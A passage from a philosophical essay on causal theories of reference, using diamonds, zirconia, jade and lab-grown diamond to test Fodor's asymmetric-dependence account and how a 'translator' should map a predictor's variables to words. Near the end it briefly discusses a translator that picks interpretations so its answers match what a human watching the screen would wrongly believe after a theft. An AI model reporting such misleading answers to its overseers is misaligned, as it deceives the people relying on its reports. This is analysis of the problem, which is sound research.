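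Cummins made this objection using mice and shrews. If we break each link by changing how that kind of stone looks, neither link depends on the other, because people still apply the word to the kind that hasn't changed. If we break each link by having people drop the word, both links break, so each depends on the other. The asymmetry appears only if we break the zirconia link by changing how zirconia looks and the diamond link by having people drop the word.

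Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to someone who accepts this and says the definition is just a bit messy. But he finds it hard to believe that such a contrived pair of conditions is *why* a symbol means mouse.

Wallis, in an online survey of causal theories, describes a case where the dependence seems to run the wrong way. You recognise your car by certain features. If someone resprays it, you will stop recognising it but will still be fooled by a car that looks the way yours used to. If instead you change your mind about what your car looks like, you will stop being fooled by the other car, but you will also stop recognising your own.

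### Which change is the smallest?

Fodor answered this sort of objection in replying to the philosopher Ned Block. Block pointed out that the sound "cow" might have meant tree, in which case trees would prompt it and cows wouldn't. Fodor replied that this situation differs from the actual one in two ways, since cows don't prompt the word and trees do. His theory requires only that some situation in which cows alone prompt the word be closer to the actual world than any in which other things prompt it and cows don't.

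This gives a single rule for reading the table: a word means whatever would be the only thing to prompt it after the smallest change to the actual situation. For only diamonds to prompt "diamond", people need a test that distinguishes diamonds from zirconias. For only zirconias to prompt it, either people need that test and a new habit of using "diamond" for the stones that fail it, or every diamond on Earth has to change its look. The first change is the smallest, so "diamond" means diamond.

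On Boghossian's restatement of the theory, a symbol means whatever is its only cause in the nearest situation where it has just one cause. He concludes that Fodor has proposed another version of the normal-conditions repair, with that situation in place of the laboratory. Fodor objected that his rivals' ideal conditions could actually occur, whereas his own situations break a law and so can't. Boghossian accepts this difference but argues that it doesn't help Fodor.

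One of Boghossian's reasons is that almost any belief can lead somebody to apply a word to almost anything. A person with excellent eyesight and good equipment may still call a moissanite a diamond because of a forged inscription, or because someone they trust said it was one. A situation where only diamonds prompt the word has to exclude all such beliefs. Boghossian thinks nobody could specify such a situation without already knowing which beliefs are about diamonds.

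Boghossian also asks how we measure nearness. Fodor's argument assumes that H2O and XYZ are equally hard to make detectable, so that only the change of habit affects which world is nearer. Boghossian imagines that a tiny alteration to the tissue in our nostrils would make XYZ smell foul. XYZ would then be easy to pick out, while picking out H2O from everything else might still require large changes to us and our surroundings.

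The objection works only if there are more than two kinds of clear stone. If diamond and zirconia were the only ones, anything that made zirconia stand out would make diamond stand out too, and Fodor's argument would work. But there are also glass and moissanite. Suppose a slight change to our eyes made zirconia, and nothing else, glow green. For people to call only zirconias "diamond" would then take that change and a new habit, whereas for them to call only diamonds "diamond" would take ways of detecting zirconia, glass, moissanite and every other look-alike.

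The diamonds-only situation still seems nearer in the sense that matters, because in it people mean the same thing by the word. Fodor can't count that similarity, since meaning is what he wants to explain. He replies that the extra change is a change in a disposition, which may be a physical state, and that he can count it without mentioning that it is an intention. Boghossian answers that if we count only physical changes, there is no reason to expect this one to outweigh all the others.

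Putnam devoted a lecture, *A Theory of Reference*, to Fodor's theory, and doubted that there is any fact about nearness for it to appeal to. If someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat", he would ask what situation they had in mind. If they answered that they meant one in which the word referred to something else, they would be using the notion of reference to define reference.

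Putnam applied this to soldiers and people who pretend to be soldiers, both of whom prompt the word "soldier". He thought that if the pretenders stopped prompting it, the most likely reason would be that the word had come to mean something else, in which case real soldiers would stop prompting it too. Fodor could say instead that people had learned to spot every pretender, but this would take extraordinary abilities. Diamonds are an easier case because laboratories already identify the stones that people mistake for them. If everybody did what gemmologists do now, only diamonds would prompt the word "diamond".

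Putnam himself suggested a similar way out for Fodor in another case. Pictures of cats prompt the word "cat". If they stopped doing so, the reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats look like. Cats would then stop prompting the word too, so the dependence would be symmetric. But biologists would still recognise cats, so cats would still sometimes prompt the word, which may be all Fodor needs.

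A deeper objection concerns the notion of a cause. When a pressure cooker explodes, we say the stuck valve caused it, not the absence of holes in the rest of the pot, though holes would have prevented the explosion. Which factor we call the cause depends on what interests us. If Fodor instead counts every contributing factor as a cause, he has to include the past behaviour of English speakers. Cats prompt the word "cat" only because of that behaviour, but the behaviour would still prompt the word if "cat" meant something else. The link between cats and "cat" would then depend asymmetrically on the link between past behaviour and "cat", so "cat" would refer to the past behaviour of English speakers. Fodor therefore has to use the everyday notion of a cause, which Putnam argues already involves being interested in something, and so being able to think about it.

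### Kinds that a speaker cannot tell apart

Suppose a buyer's only testing tool is a thermal probe, and the buyer has never heard of moissanite. Diamonds and moissanites both look right to the buyer, and both pass the probe. Given the buyer's abilities, nothing could stop one kind of stone from prompting the buyer's "diamond" without also stopping the other. The dependence is symmetric, so condition 3 fails for both diamond and moissanite.

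Diamond-or-moissanite also fails Fodor's conditions. Breaking its link to the word breaks the links of both diamond and moissanite, but for this buyer, breaking either stone's link also breaks the link of the disjunction, so the dependence is not asymmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa and, implicitly, to Brian McLaughlin. The buyer's "diamond" covered both stones on the naive causal standard, but it has no referent on Fodor's theory because nothing meets the conditions.

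One reply is that the buyer could learn to spot moissanite with a loupe and would still recognise as many diamonds as before. This works only if the dispositions that count include what the buyer would do with more training or better equipment. Cummins notes that it might not work even then, because learning about look-alikes may just make people unsure about both kinds, and experts who understand a difference may still be unable to detect it. His example is doctors who can explain how two diseases differ but still confuse them in patients.

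Boghossian gives an extreme case of this with an imaginary substance, ABC. It is a different kind of stuff from water, but the difference shows only in gravitational fields as strong as those inside black holes, where no human could survive long enough to measure anything, whatever their training or equipment. If ABC existed only on Pluto, condition 2 would exclude it, because it would never have prompted anybody to say "water". But if there were traces of it in our lakes and rivers, and it occasionally prompted the word, Fodor couldn't exclude it. Boghossian thinks it would still be an impurity rather than water, like pyrites among samples of gold.

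Fodor conceded that his theory makes meaning depend slightly on what people can detect, but he thought this harmless because the theory requires them to distinguish what a word refers to only from other things that have actually prompted the word. Boghossian thinks this misses the point. If two kinds of stuff really differ, he sees no reason why a word couldn't apply to only one of them, even if nobody can tell them apart.

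### Appearances, electrodes and stray sounds

Asymmetric dependence has the same problem with appearance as the rules that compare probabilities. In the model, diamonds prompt the word "diamond" only through their look. If the link between that look and the word breaks, for whatever reason, diamonds no longer prompt the word. But if diamonds came to look different, they would stop prompting the word, while anything with the old look would still prompt it. So the diamond's link to the word depends on the look's link and not the reverse, and by Fodor's conditions "diamond" means a certain look.

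Fodor replied that no single appearance plays this role. People may identify a diamond by its glitter, a probe's reading, a laboratory certificate or a jeweller's remark. With enough background knowledge, almost any clue will do. The list of appearances is therefore open-ended, and he held that a simple symbol can't mean an open-ended list.

Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge Fodor's reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows why having many appearances may not save the theory. If we cut diamonds off from all their appearances at once, glitter still prompts the word, and so does a good probe reading. Condition 3 requires these links to depend on the diamond's link, and they don't. But no single appearance can replace the diamond either, because diamonds would go on prompting the word through the others. There is then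 no link on which all the others depend, so the theory again gives the word no meaning.

Other causes act directly on the brain. A symbol in the mind is presumably some pattern of brain activity, so electrodes fired in the right sequence could produce it, as might a blow to the head, a hallucinogenic drug or a tumour. None of these seems to depend on the fact that diamonds also produce the pattern, but condition 3 requires *every* other cause to depend on diamonds. Adams and Aizawa (1993), in *Fodorian Semantics, Pathologies, and "Block's Problem"*, argue that such causes are a serious threat to Fodor's theory, although Block's objection isn't.

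Uslu replies that these are only secondary causes, because a drug can't make you think of a cow unless you already know what it is like to see one. Aytekin and Sayan argue that milk isn't like a horse on a dark night. Milk makes people think of cows without looking like a cow, so they see no reason why it should stop doing so if cows did. Uslu similarly answers that milk and cows have a historical connection. But Fodor's dependence is supposed to hold now, regardless of how it came about. If past acquaintance with cows is what makes the drug's effect depend on them, then the girl's past acquaintance with paste should count too, and her "diamond" would mean paste.

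A developer working with the spoken word can avoid the electrode cases by counting only applications to stones, as the stone log does, but other things can still prompt the sound of the word. Mariano observes that the letters "cow" occur inside "cowage", the name of a plant, and that cowage would prompt them even if cows didn't. Diamondback rattlesnakes and baseball fields likewise prompt the sound "diamond". To exclude these, the developer must first decide which utterances are uses of the *word*, which requires knowing something about its meaning.

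Mariano also points out that one kind of thing prompts different words, which is the second half of the disjunction problem. In the log, people called ten diamonds something else, presumably glass or zirconia. Fodor's conditions determine which cause of the word "diamond" it refers to, so they don't explain why the expression for diamonds is "diamond" and not "diamond or glass".

### Why would the dependence hold at all?

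Even if Fodor's critics are wrong on every point so far, and zirconia does prompt the word "diamond" only because diamond does, Fodor can't use the natural explanation, that people know what the word means and mistake zirconia for diamond, because he wanted to explain the word's meaning by this dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes versions of this objection to Seager, Adams and Aizawa, Wallis, and Martha Gibson. Without such an explanation, it is hard to see why zirconia couldn't cause the relevant brain activity by itself.

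Fodor's attitude to a related worry suggests how he would reply. He wrote that a theory of meaning depends on there being a reliable connection between mind and world, not on how that connection works. He needed only to describe the connection without words like "means" or "believes".

Cummins thinks the asymmetric-dependence repair is too easy. He compares it to explaining caloric, the fluid people once thought heat was, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, which identifies something without explaining what it is. The complaint is fair if the aim is to explain meaning. But someone who only wants to know which stones "diamond" refers to just needs to identify the right ones, and the repair can do that provided they can observe the dependence.

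### The withdrawal test

We can observe what people do when they learn of a mistake. A customer who calls a zirconia a diamond will usually withdraw the word after seeing a laboratory report, while one who calls a diamond a diamond will not. Fodor did not propose this withdrawal test, which is a reconstruction of his idea. He came closest in his reply to Boghossian, where he said everybody agrees that the disposition behind our use of "water" is to apply it only to things of the same kind as our local samples.

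Suppose everyone who examined a stone in the log now sees an accurate report of its composition and says again whether it is a diamond. The figures for their new answers are invented, like the rest of the log.

| Kind | Stones | Called "diamond" before | Withdrawn | Newly called "diamond" | Called "diamond" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 500 | 490 | 5 | 9 | 494 |
| Moissanite | 60 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
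| Cubic zirconia | 400 | 40 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Glass | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 584 | 95 | 9 | 498 |

The test answers Putnam's question about which situation we have in mind by specifying one in which people learn what the stone is made of and nothing else changes. It also breaks every link in the same way, which answers Cummins's complaint about Fodor's conditions. But it drops one of Fodor's two requirements, because it doesn't cover whether people would still call zirconia "diamond" if they stopped calling diamonds that.

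Even so, the test separates the cases Fodor wanted to separate. People won't take back "sibling" if you tell them that the sibling they mentioned is a brother, or a sister, but they will take back "diamond" if you tell them that their diamond is zirconium oxide.

The repair also avoids several results that refuted the counting rules. Flooding the market with zirconias would produce more mistakes, but people would withdraw those too. Under this test, "diamond" doesn't refer to crystals in general, because people withdraw the word from zirconia, which is a crystal. Nor does it refer only to brilliant-cut diamonds, because people don't withdraw the word on learning that a stone has an emerald cut. The nitrogen in some diamonds doesn't matter to the word if customers go on saying "diamond" after hearing about it.

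The diamond's look also loses its advantage. Once people have seen the reports, a stone's composition almost fully predicts whether they will call it a diamond. They stop using the word for zirconias that look right and start using it for nine of the ten diamonds they had failed to recognise.

People still don't use "diamond" to mean a stone with a certain kind of laboratory report, because they will follow the correction if the laboratory admits to having mixed up two stones. But no series of corrections could separate diamond from a stone like ABC that passes every test anybody could run.

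Unlike the normal-conditions repair, the test also gives a reason to prefer the laboratory's verdicts. Customers change their minds when they hear what the laboratory found, but a gemmologist with a full set of measurements doesn't change a verdict on hearing that three customers judged otherwise by eye. A researcher could record this asymmetric dependence between groups of speakers without first deciding what "diamond" means.

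### Where the data would come from

Moissan stopped calling his meteorite grains "diamond" once he knew their composition. Jewellers and laboratories must often see customers do the same when they bring in a stone for valuation or return one after an appraisal. They could record what the customer called the stone before and after seeing the result, which published laboratory notes usually leave out. For Tsang's rough moissanite, for instance, it would be useful to know what the owner called it after hearing the result.

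A controlled experiment would be better because it could control the wording of the laboratory's report, which matters a great deal. If the wording is "this is not a diamond", a customer who stops using the word for the stone may only be deferring to the laboratory. The test would then show that customers defer to experts, and the experts' definition would determine which stones the customers call diamonds. A neutral report would give the stone's composition and measurements without using the word. But a customer who doesn't know that diamond is carbon couldn't use that information, so the report would also have to compare the stone with others, for example by stating that it is made of different material from the stones in most old diamond rings.

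Whoever writes that sentence has to choose the comparison stones. The girl who learned the word from paste, if asked to compare with "the stones you learned the word from", would keep the word for glass and stop using it for diamond. A comparison with the stones in jewellers' vaults would probably do the opposite, if she wants to use the word as other people do. The experiment should therefore include both comparisons, and the difference between the results would show how far a speaker's word depends on other people's samples.

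Simulated speakers would be cheaper. A developer could have a language model play thousands of customers and vary the reports by composition, cut, colour, nitrogen content and comparison stones. But language models learn from text full of experts' definitions, so a simulated customer may withdraw "diamond" from silicon carbide because the model has learned the chemistry. A real customer would do so because the laboratory has a good reputation, or might not do so at all. The developer would need to check a sample of the simulated answers against real customers' answers, particularly for neutral reports.

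The test depends heavily on experts. Laboratory reports have to be true, since customers would presumably stop applying the word to real diamonds just as readily if a laboratory told them to. Experts also decide what to measure, and their instruments limit which look-alikes anyone can stop calling "diamond". The test also relies on people's intention to use "diamond" for the same kind of thing as everybody else. Fodor couldn't have accepted that as an explanation of meaning, but the vault's owners can rely on it because they already have the intention and want to know what their question is about.

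The owners couldn't apply the test directly to the stone on the pedestal, because they would first need a true report of its composition in words they understood. If they could get that from the machine, they would hardly need the translator. They would have to run the test beforehand on stones that a laboratory had examined, and use the results to choose which of the machine's variables to match with "diamond".

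## When the disjunctive reading is correct: jade and lab-grown diamond

The repairs are all meant to show that "diamond" refers only to diamond, but some words refer to two kinds of thing. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and a jeweller who sells either as jade is telling the truth. A repair that always assigned a word a single kind would be right about "diamond" but would wrongly imply that many people's jade is fake.

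### How "jade" came to cover two minerals

Nephrite is a tough rock of matted fibres rich in calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a compound of sodium, aluminium and silica. They can look and feel much the same when carved and polished. Putnam used them as a real-life counterpart to Twin Earth. He wrote that the Chinese recognise no difference between the two minerals, and that "jade" applies to both. He argued that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would similarly say there were two kinds of water.

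LaPorte (2009), in *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence*, disputes the familiar view that scientists discover the natures of kinds that people named long before. Jade is one of the main examples in the book the chapter comes from, which was first published in 2003. Levy reviews the book in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* and explains why LaPorte thinks Putnam got the history of jade wrong. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before they met jadeite, and they knew nephrite well enough to see at once that the new stone was different. They were like a visitor to Twin Earth who already knows that XYZ isn't H2O. If Putnam were right about such cases, they should have refused to call the new stone jade, but after a period of debate they decided to call it jade.

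LaPorte concludes that the earlier use of the word left the matter open, so the carvers would have been equally right to refuse. He says the same about water. If we found XYZ, we could decide that it is water or that it isn't, and neither would be a mistake.

Other histories support LaPorte's chronology. The archaeologist Barnes reports that a little Burmese jade reached China from the thirteenth century, but commercial imports began only after 1784. *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a history of the names for jade, reports that the Chinese understood that the Burmese stone differed from their own and gave it a separate name, *fei cui*, after the kingfisher.

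It is less clear that the older Chinese word, *yù*, ever referred to nephrite alone. Liu and colleagues list agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli among the stones it covers, and compare it to the English word "pearl", which people use for several quite different things. One of China's four traditional "great jades" is turquoise. Another, from Dushan, consists mainly of two minerals that are neither nephrite nor jadeite, and people were mining it by about 6000 BCE. If *yù* already meant something like "fine stone for carving", applying it to jadeite didn't change its meaning much. Levy similarly suggests that if Chinese speakers distinguish nephrite from jadeite when it matters, calling both jade may be no more significant than calling koalas "bears".

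The European word fits Putnam's argument better. It comes from the Spanish *piedra de ijada*, "stone for the loins", because the Spanish believed that a green stone from Central America cured kidney complaints. That stone was what we now call jadeite, but Europeans also came to use "jade" for nephrite from Asia, without knowing that the two were different minerals. The French chemist Alexis Damour discovered the difference by analysing a white piece of jade in 1846 and some bright green pieces in 1863, and he named the mineral in the green pieces jadeite. Europeans kept using "jade" for both minerals after they learned of the difference.

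According to Liu and colleagues, Damour also mistook the white stone for the American stone, which Europeans were already selling as "nephrite", and so he gave it that name. The American stone was the other mineral, but "nephrite" has meant the white stone's mineral ever since.

Even "nephrite or jadeite" is a little too simple. *Fei cui* is a rock in which jadeite is often mixed with two related minerals, omphacite and kosmochlor, and some traditional varieties are mostly omphacite or mostly kosmochlor. Trade rules in China and Hong Kong don't require a detailed analysis, partly because few laboratories could do one reliably. So a translator that matched "jade" strictly to nephrite and jadeite would reject some stones that the trade accepts. Putnam allowed for this, since he thought the things a word covers might turn out to have so many different hidden structures that appearance would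 decide what counts.

### Why zirconia is different

People have applied "jade" to both nephrite and jadeite, and "diamond" to both diamond and zirconia, but the withdrawal test gives different results for the two words. People usually take back "diamond" when they learn that a stone is zirconia, but they go on calling a bangle jade when they learn that it is jadeite. The test therefore assigns one kind to "diamond" and two to "jade", without a special rule for or against disjunctions. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would force a choice between nephrite and jadeite.

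Nobody could have predicted from the stones alone that people would keep "jade" for both minerals. Levy describes LaPorte's comparison of topaz and ruby. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones of basically the same composition when they found them. But "ruby" still applies only to red stones, although stones of other colours have the same structure. Another review of LaPorte's book, *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts jade with whales. Experts persuaded the public that whales aren't fish, but nobody persuaded the public to stop calling one of the two minerals jade. The reviewer takes LaPorte to have shown that people follow no consistent policy in such cases. Somebody building a translator would therefore need evidence about each word separately.

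### The same crystal with a different origin

Manufacturers can now grow diamonds in a few weeks by squeezing carbon in a hot press or depositing it from a gas. A lab-grown diamond has the same lattice, hardness and refractive index as a mined one, and it passes a thermal probe because it conducts heat the same way. A jeweller with a loupe usually can't tell them apart, but a well-equipped laboratory can, because growth leaves patterns inside a crystal and the impurities tend to differ.

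Official definitions differ on whether a lab-grown stone is a diamond without qualification. The 2012 version of the US Federal Trade Commission's jewellery guides defined diamond as a *natural* mineral. In 2018 the Commission deleted the word "natural", on the ground that manufacturers could now make stones with essentially the same properties as mined ones. Under the guides, sellers should still tell buyers that a stone is lab-grown, for example by putting "laboratory-grown" or "laboratory-created" directly before "diamond". But under ISO 18323, an international standard for the diamond trade, "diamond" with nothing added means a natural diamond.

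Some grading laboratories have begun to treat lab-grown diamonds less like mined ones. In 2025 GIA stopped grading them on the colour and clarity scales it had developed for mined diamonds and began sorting them into two broad categories, "premium" and "standard". It explained that more than 95% of the lab-grown stones entering the market fell within a narrow range. HRD Antwerp, a Belgian laboratory, announced the same year that it would stop grading loose lab-grown diamonds in 2026. The International Gemological Institute, which grades a great many of them, kept the traditional scales. Almost all the diamond in industrial saws and drills is synthetic, and its users generally just call it diamond.

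Suppose a dealer says that a lab-grown stone isn't a real diamond and a toolmaker says that it is. They can agree about every atom in the stone and about the factory it came from, so more chemistry won't settle the disagreement. Reinikainen's proposal favours the toolmaker, because the lattice explains most of the stone's other properties. But the dealer cares about the stone's price and rarity, which its origin explains better.

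Putnam also allowed for this. He held that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in *important* physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" may mean chemically pure water in one context and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. He usually took underlying structure to be the important property, which would make a lab-grown stone a diamond, but he didn't think this held in every context.

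### Was the answer there all along?

On one view, the word's reference was settled from the start and people only had to discover it. *Knowledge of Manifest Natural Kinds* (Soames 2004) gives a version in which "gold" refers to the unique substance that all or nearly all typical samples of gold consist of, and that none or nearly none of the typical samples of non-gold consist of. Things are the same substance if they have the same basic physical constitution. If "diamond" works the same way, the word already applied to lab-grown diamonds before anybody had made one, and the Federal Trade Commission corrected an old mistake in 2018.

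This gives a definite answer because Soames specifies that the word is for a *substance*. If the people who introduced "diamond" had wanted a word for something that comes out of the ground, the same samples would have led to the dealer's answer. This is the qua problem again, with origin in place of "crystal" or "mammal". The formula also does badly with "jade". If the original samples were all nephrite, then jadeite isn't jade, and if they were a fairly even mixture of the two, there was no unique substance for the word to refer to.

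LaPorte thinks that earlier use left the question open and people later decided it. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, defends something similar with an example from chemistry. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that some substances could not be separated chemically but had different atomic weights. One was radium G, which forms when radium decays. Its calculated weight was 206.0, while the accepted figure for lead was 207.1. Soddy wrote that such substances should be lead, but he also wrote of them as distinct elements, and his colleague Alexander Russell thought that radium G was a different element that couldn't be separated from lead.

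Chemists kept using both ways of speaking for about a decade before settling on the current one, in which lead is a single element with several isotopes. Schloeder found no trace of a debate about what "lead" really meant. He argues that if the word's existing meaning had determined the answer, chemists should have tried to find it, since they care about the truth. Instead they chose the more convenient description, and nobody thinks they did anything wrong.

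A defender of Soames could reply that when chemists adopt a new definition, they change which sentences are true but don't change anything about lead. They might reasonably ignore even a perfectly definite old meaning if it got in their way. So the episode shows that chemists didn't feel bound by the old meaning, but not that the old meaning was indefinite. This difference may not matter much to a translator, because either way the old use of a word doesn't reliably predict what people will call a new case.

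Schloeder also disagrees with LaPorte's view that the openness involved is hidden vagueness, like the question of how many feathers make a bird. An atom either has 82 protons or it doesn't, and radium G wasn't a borderline case on any scale that chemists had. Lab-grown diamond resembles lead in this respect. Neither its lattice nor its origin is vague, and the only doubt is which of them determines whether the word applies.

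The philosopher Hartry Field suggested a third possibility in 1973. Physicists now distinguish an object's proper mass, which doesn't depend on its motion, from its relativistic mass, which does. Newton didn't know of this distinction, so it seems arbitrary to say that he meant one and not the other. Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" *partially referred* to both. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Raatikainen, in *Indeterminacy and reference*, thinks the causal picture of reference should include something like this, and notes that if later groundings count, a word's reference can become more definite over time.

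Partial reference to two kinds gives different answers from a disjunctive referent, though the two are easy to confuse. The table compares them, assuming that "diamond" has one reading that covers any stone with the diamond lattice and another that covers only mined ones, and that "jade" has one reading for each mineral.

| What somebody says | On the first reading | On the second reading | If the word partially refers to each | If the word means "either" |
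|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a diamond", of a mined diamond | true | true | true | true |
| "That's a diamond", of a lab-grown diamond | true | false | neither | true |
| "That's a diamond", of a moissanite | false | false | false | false |
| "That's jade", of nephrite | true | false | neither | true |
| "That's jade", of jadeite | false | true | neither | true |
| "That's jade", of green glass | false | false | false | false |

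For "jade", only the last column is right, because people who know about the two minerals call a nephrite bangle jade without hesitation. For lab-grown diamond, "neither" seems to describe the current confusion better, at least among jewellers, while toolmakers have in effect settled on "true".

Schloeder rejects partial reference because he thinks it still settles too much. If "radium G is lead" had been neither true nor false, that would itself have been a fact about lead, and it would have counted in favour of dropping the word. This is an objection to partial reference as an account of how science proceeds, and it is weaker against the modest practice of using "neither" to mark cases where a one-word answer would mislead somebody.

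### What people do when asked

So far these positions have relied on philosophers' sense of how people talk, which experimenters have tried to check. Many describe an imaginary case and ask people what a word refers to. Devitt objects that this tests people's opinions about reference, which may be no better than their opinions about grammar. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, he and Brian Porter instead tried to observe people using a word.

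The experimenters told participants that medieval scholars had described an animal called the catoblepas, like a bull but with a very heavy head, scales on its back and poisonous breath. They added that no such animal existed, and that historians had discovered the scholars were describing wildebeest they had seen and misunderstood. If a word refers to whatever people originally applied it to, catoblepas are real wildebeest, but if it refers to whatever fits the description, there are none.

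Devitt and Porter asked 80 people what textbooks should say about the catoblepas. Of the 53 answers they could classify, 30 (57%) treated the animals as real and 23 treated them as non-existent. They then gave two other groups a single statement each to judge. In one group, 34 of 38 people (89%) agreed that catoblepas were real animals that had been falsely described. In the other, 33 of 40 (82.5%) agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Both groups were confident. Finally, they showed 62 people both statements, one after the other, and half contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both.

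Devitt and Porter had hoped to confirm the causal theory. They concluded that their test was faulty, because the participants had first encountered "catoblepas" only a minute earlier and had no settled way of using it. They also suspect that no single theory fits every word for a kind. Biologists' "echidna" may refer through causes and "predator" through a description, while everyday words such as "water" and "salmon" may depend partly on both.

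Earlier studies reviewed in their paper also found a mixture. In 1996 Braisby, Franks and Hampton tested familiar words such as "cat" and found that 58% of responses in one experiment and 76% in another agreed with Kripke and Putnam. In 2009 Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17% chose that option. This seems to count against the explanation that kind words are ambiguous and that some people had one meaning in mind and some the other. In 2012 Genone and Lombrozo found that most of their participants used both the description and the causal history in judging what a word referred to.

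The most relevant result for lab-grown diamond comes from Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), who described a fish created by altering the genes of salmon. People were less inclined to count it as a salmon in a scientific context than in a legal one. The fish was the same in both contexts, so the purpose of the question affected the answer.

These results suggest some changes to the withdrawal test. It should use familiar words and ask people to describe the stone themselves, since many people will agree with whatever statement they are shown. It should also vary what people want the stone for. Suppose 100 of the diamonds in the stone log are lab-grown, and 40 of the people who examined them stop saying "diamond" when told this in the report. (The figures are invented.) That is far from the rates for ordinary diamonds, where 5 of 490 people withdrew the word, and for moissanite, where 47 of 50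 did. Rounding 40% down and concluding that lab-grown stones are simply diamonds would be a mistake, because the 40 might all be buying engagement rings, or they might call the same stone a diamond if they wanted it for a drill.

### What the translator should answer

Suppose the thieves now replace the vault's mined diamond with a lab-grown one of the same size and cut, and the owners ask whether there is still a diamond on the pedestal. "Yes" is true under the US definition, and "no" is true under the international standard. The owners could reasonably feel deceived by "yes", and "no" might make them think the pedestal was empty or held glass. A better answer is "there is a lab-grown diamond there", which is true on every reading and lets the owners work out whether they have been robbed.

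This suggests that if every reading held by a substantial share of speakers gives the same answer, the translator should give that answer, so a moissanite gets a plain "no". If the readings give different answers, the translator should name the difference behind them. The withdrawal test keeps the list of differences short, because the translator needn't mention one that leads nobody to take back the word, such as nitrogen content.

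The answer to "Is this jade?" is yes for both jadeite and nephrite, since speakers agree that both count. If someone swaps an owner's fine green jadeite bangle for a cheap nephrite one, "yes, there is jade in the box" is still true, even though the owner has lost a great deal of money. The disjunctive reading is correct here, but the owner would have done better to ask about the particular bangle.

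The policy also depends on what the machine has represented. A mined diamond and a lab-grown one look the same on camera, so a predictor trained only to forecast footage may have no variable that differs between them. Its translator would then have no information for answering "lab-grown", however well the developers understood the word.

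## How a richer world model changes the choice between candidates

A more detailed predictor could have a variable that separates lab-grown diamonds from mined ones, and the owners could then learn from its translator which of the two is on the pedestal. But a more detailed model also contains more things that "diamond" might refer to, and the evidence for choosing between them is still what people have said about particular stones.

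A world model must be detailed enough to distinguish diamond from its imitations. Suppose a model represents stones only by how they glitter and whether they pass a thermal probe. Diamond and moissanite are the same thing in that model. When a jeweller's probe accepts a moissanite, nothing in the model corresponds to the jeweller's mistake, and no amount of training could match "diamond" to diamond alone. A model with separate variables for the carbon lattice, silicon carbide and zirconium oxide can represent the mistake. It contains the right candidate referent, but the translator still has to find it among the others.

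### How to make any set of answers true

A model that sorts stones into four kinds has 16 candidate classes for "diamond", including the empty class, because each kind is either in the class or out of it. With 20 kinds there are more than a million classes. A model that can tell every stone in the stone log apart has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. One of these contains exactly the 584 stones that people called diamonds, which makes every application correct. This is the class that made the best-trigger rule fail.

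Putnam developed this kind of observation into an argument about whole languages, most famously in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. Suppose there is a diamond on the pedestal and an egg in the kitchen, and we reinterpret every word by swapping the two objects. The new "diamond" and the new "on the pedestal" both apply to the egg and not to the stone. "There is a diamond on the pedestal" is still true, but now because of the egg, and "There is an egg in the kitchen" is still true because of the stone. No sentence changes from true to false, so collecting more true sentences can't rule out the scrambled interpretation.

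This scrambling wouldn't hurt the vault's owners, because if the translator applies the same swap to every situation, each question keeps the answer it had before. The owners should worry about a translator that picks a new interpretation for each situation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of sentences in the standard language of logic is true under some interpretation. After a theft, a person watching the screen would say that the diamond is still there, and a translator could look for an interpretation of the machine's variables that makes this true. Its answers would be correct translations under that interpretation, but they would also be identical to the human simulator's. A larger model gives the translator more variables from which to build such an interpretation.

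### Pricing the candidates

The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam in 1984 by arguing that reference depends both on what people say and on how eligible a class is to be referred to. A class is more eligible if its members resemble one another. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as electric charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from physics. Being a diamond takes a much shorter chain than belonging to the class of all diamonds except this stone, plus an egg. So a word can refer to a natural class even if some scrambled class fits people's usage slightly better.

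An engineer could turn this into a rule by penalizing each candidate for the length of its description. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives the calculation. If a hypothesis gave probability *p* to what actually happened, encoding those results takes −log₂ *p* bits, so likely results take few bits and unlikely ones take many. If we mix many hypotheses, giving each a starting weight, the mixture needs at most −log₂ *w* more bits than a hypothesis with weight *w*. For a weight of one in a million, that is at most about 20 extra bits, however much data comes in. To compare candidates for "diamond", we add the bits needed to state each one to the bits needed to encode what people said under that candidate, and choose the smallest total.

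This rules out the class that contains exactly the 584 stones. That class leaves no mistakes to penalize, but picking out 584 stones from 1,000 takes about 974 bits. Plain "diamond" has a much smaller total number of bits, as the calculation below shows. So a penalty for length can do the job Lewis wanted naturalness to do, at least against classes that only a long list could describe. It works less well against a candidate that is both short and wrong.

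### The stone log in bits

The table shows how many bits it takes to account for the log under different assumptions about people's mistakes. The counts are for a machine that knows what each stone is made of, and they exclude the bits needed to state the candidate.

| Candidate referent | Stones mislabelled | One error rate throughout | One rate in the laboratory, one elsewhere | A separate rate for each kind | At most 1% in the laboratory, any rate for each kind elsewhere |
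|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 104 | 482 | 446 | 316 | 261 |
| Diamond or moissanite | 64 | 343 | 342 | 316 | 328 |
| Crystal | 384 | 961 | 958 | 316 | 858 |
| Any of the four kinds | 416 | 980 | 974 | 316 | 924 |

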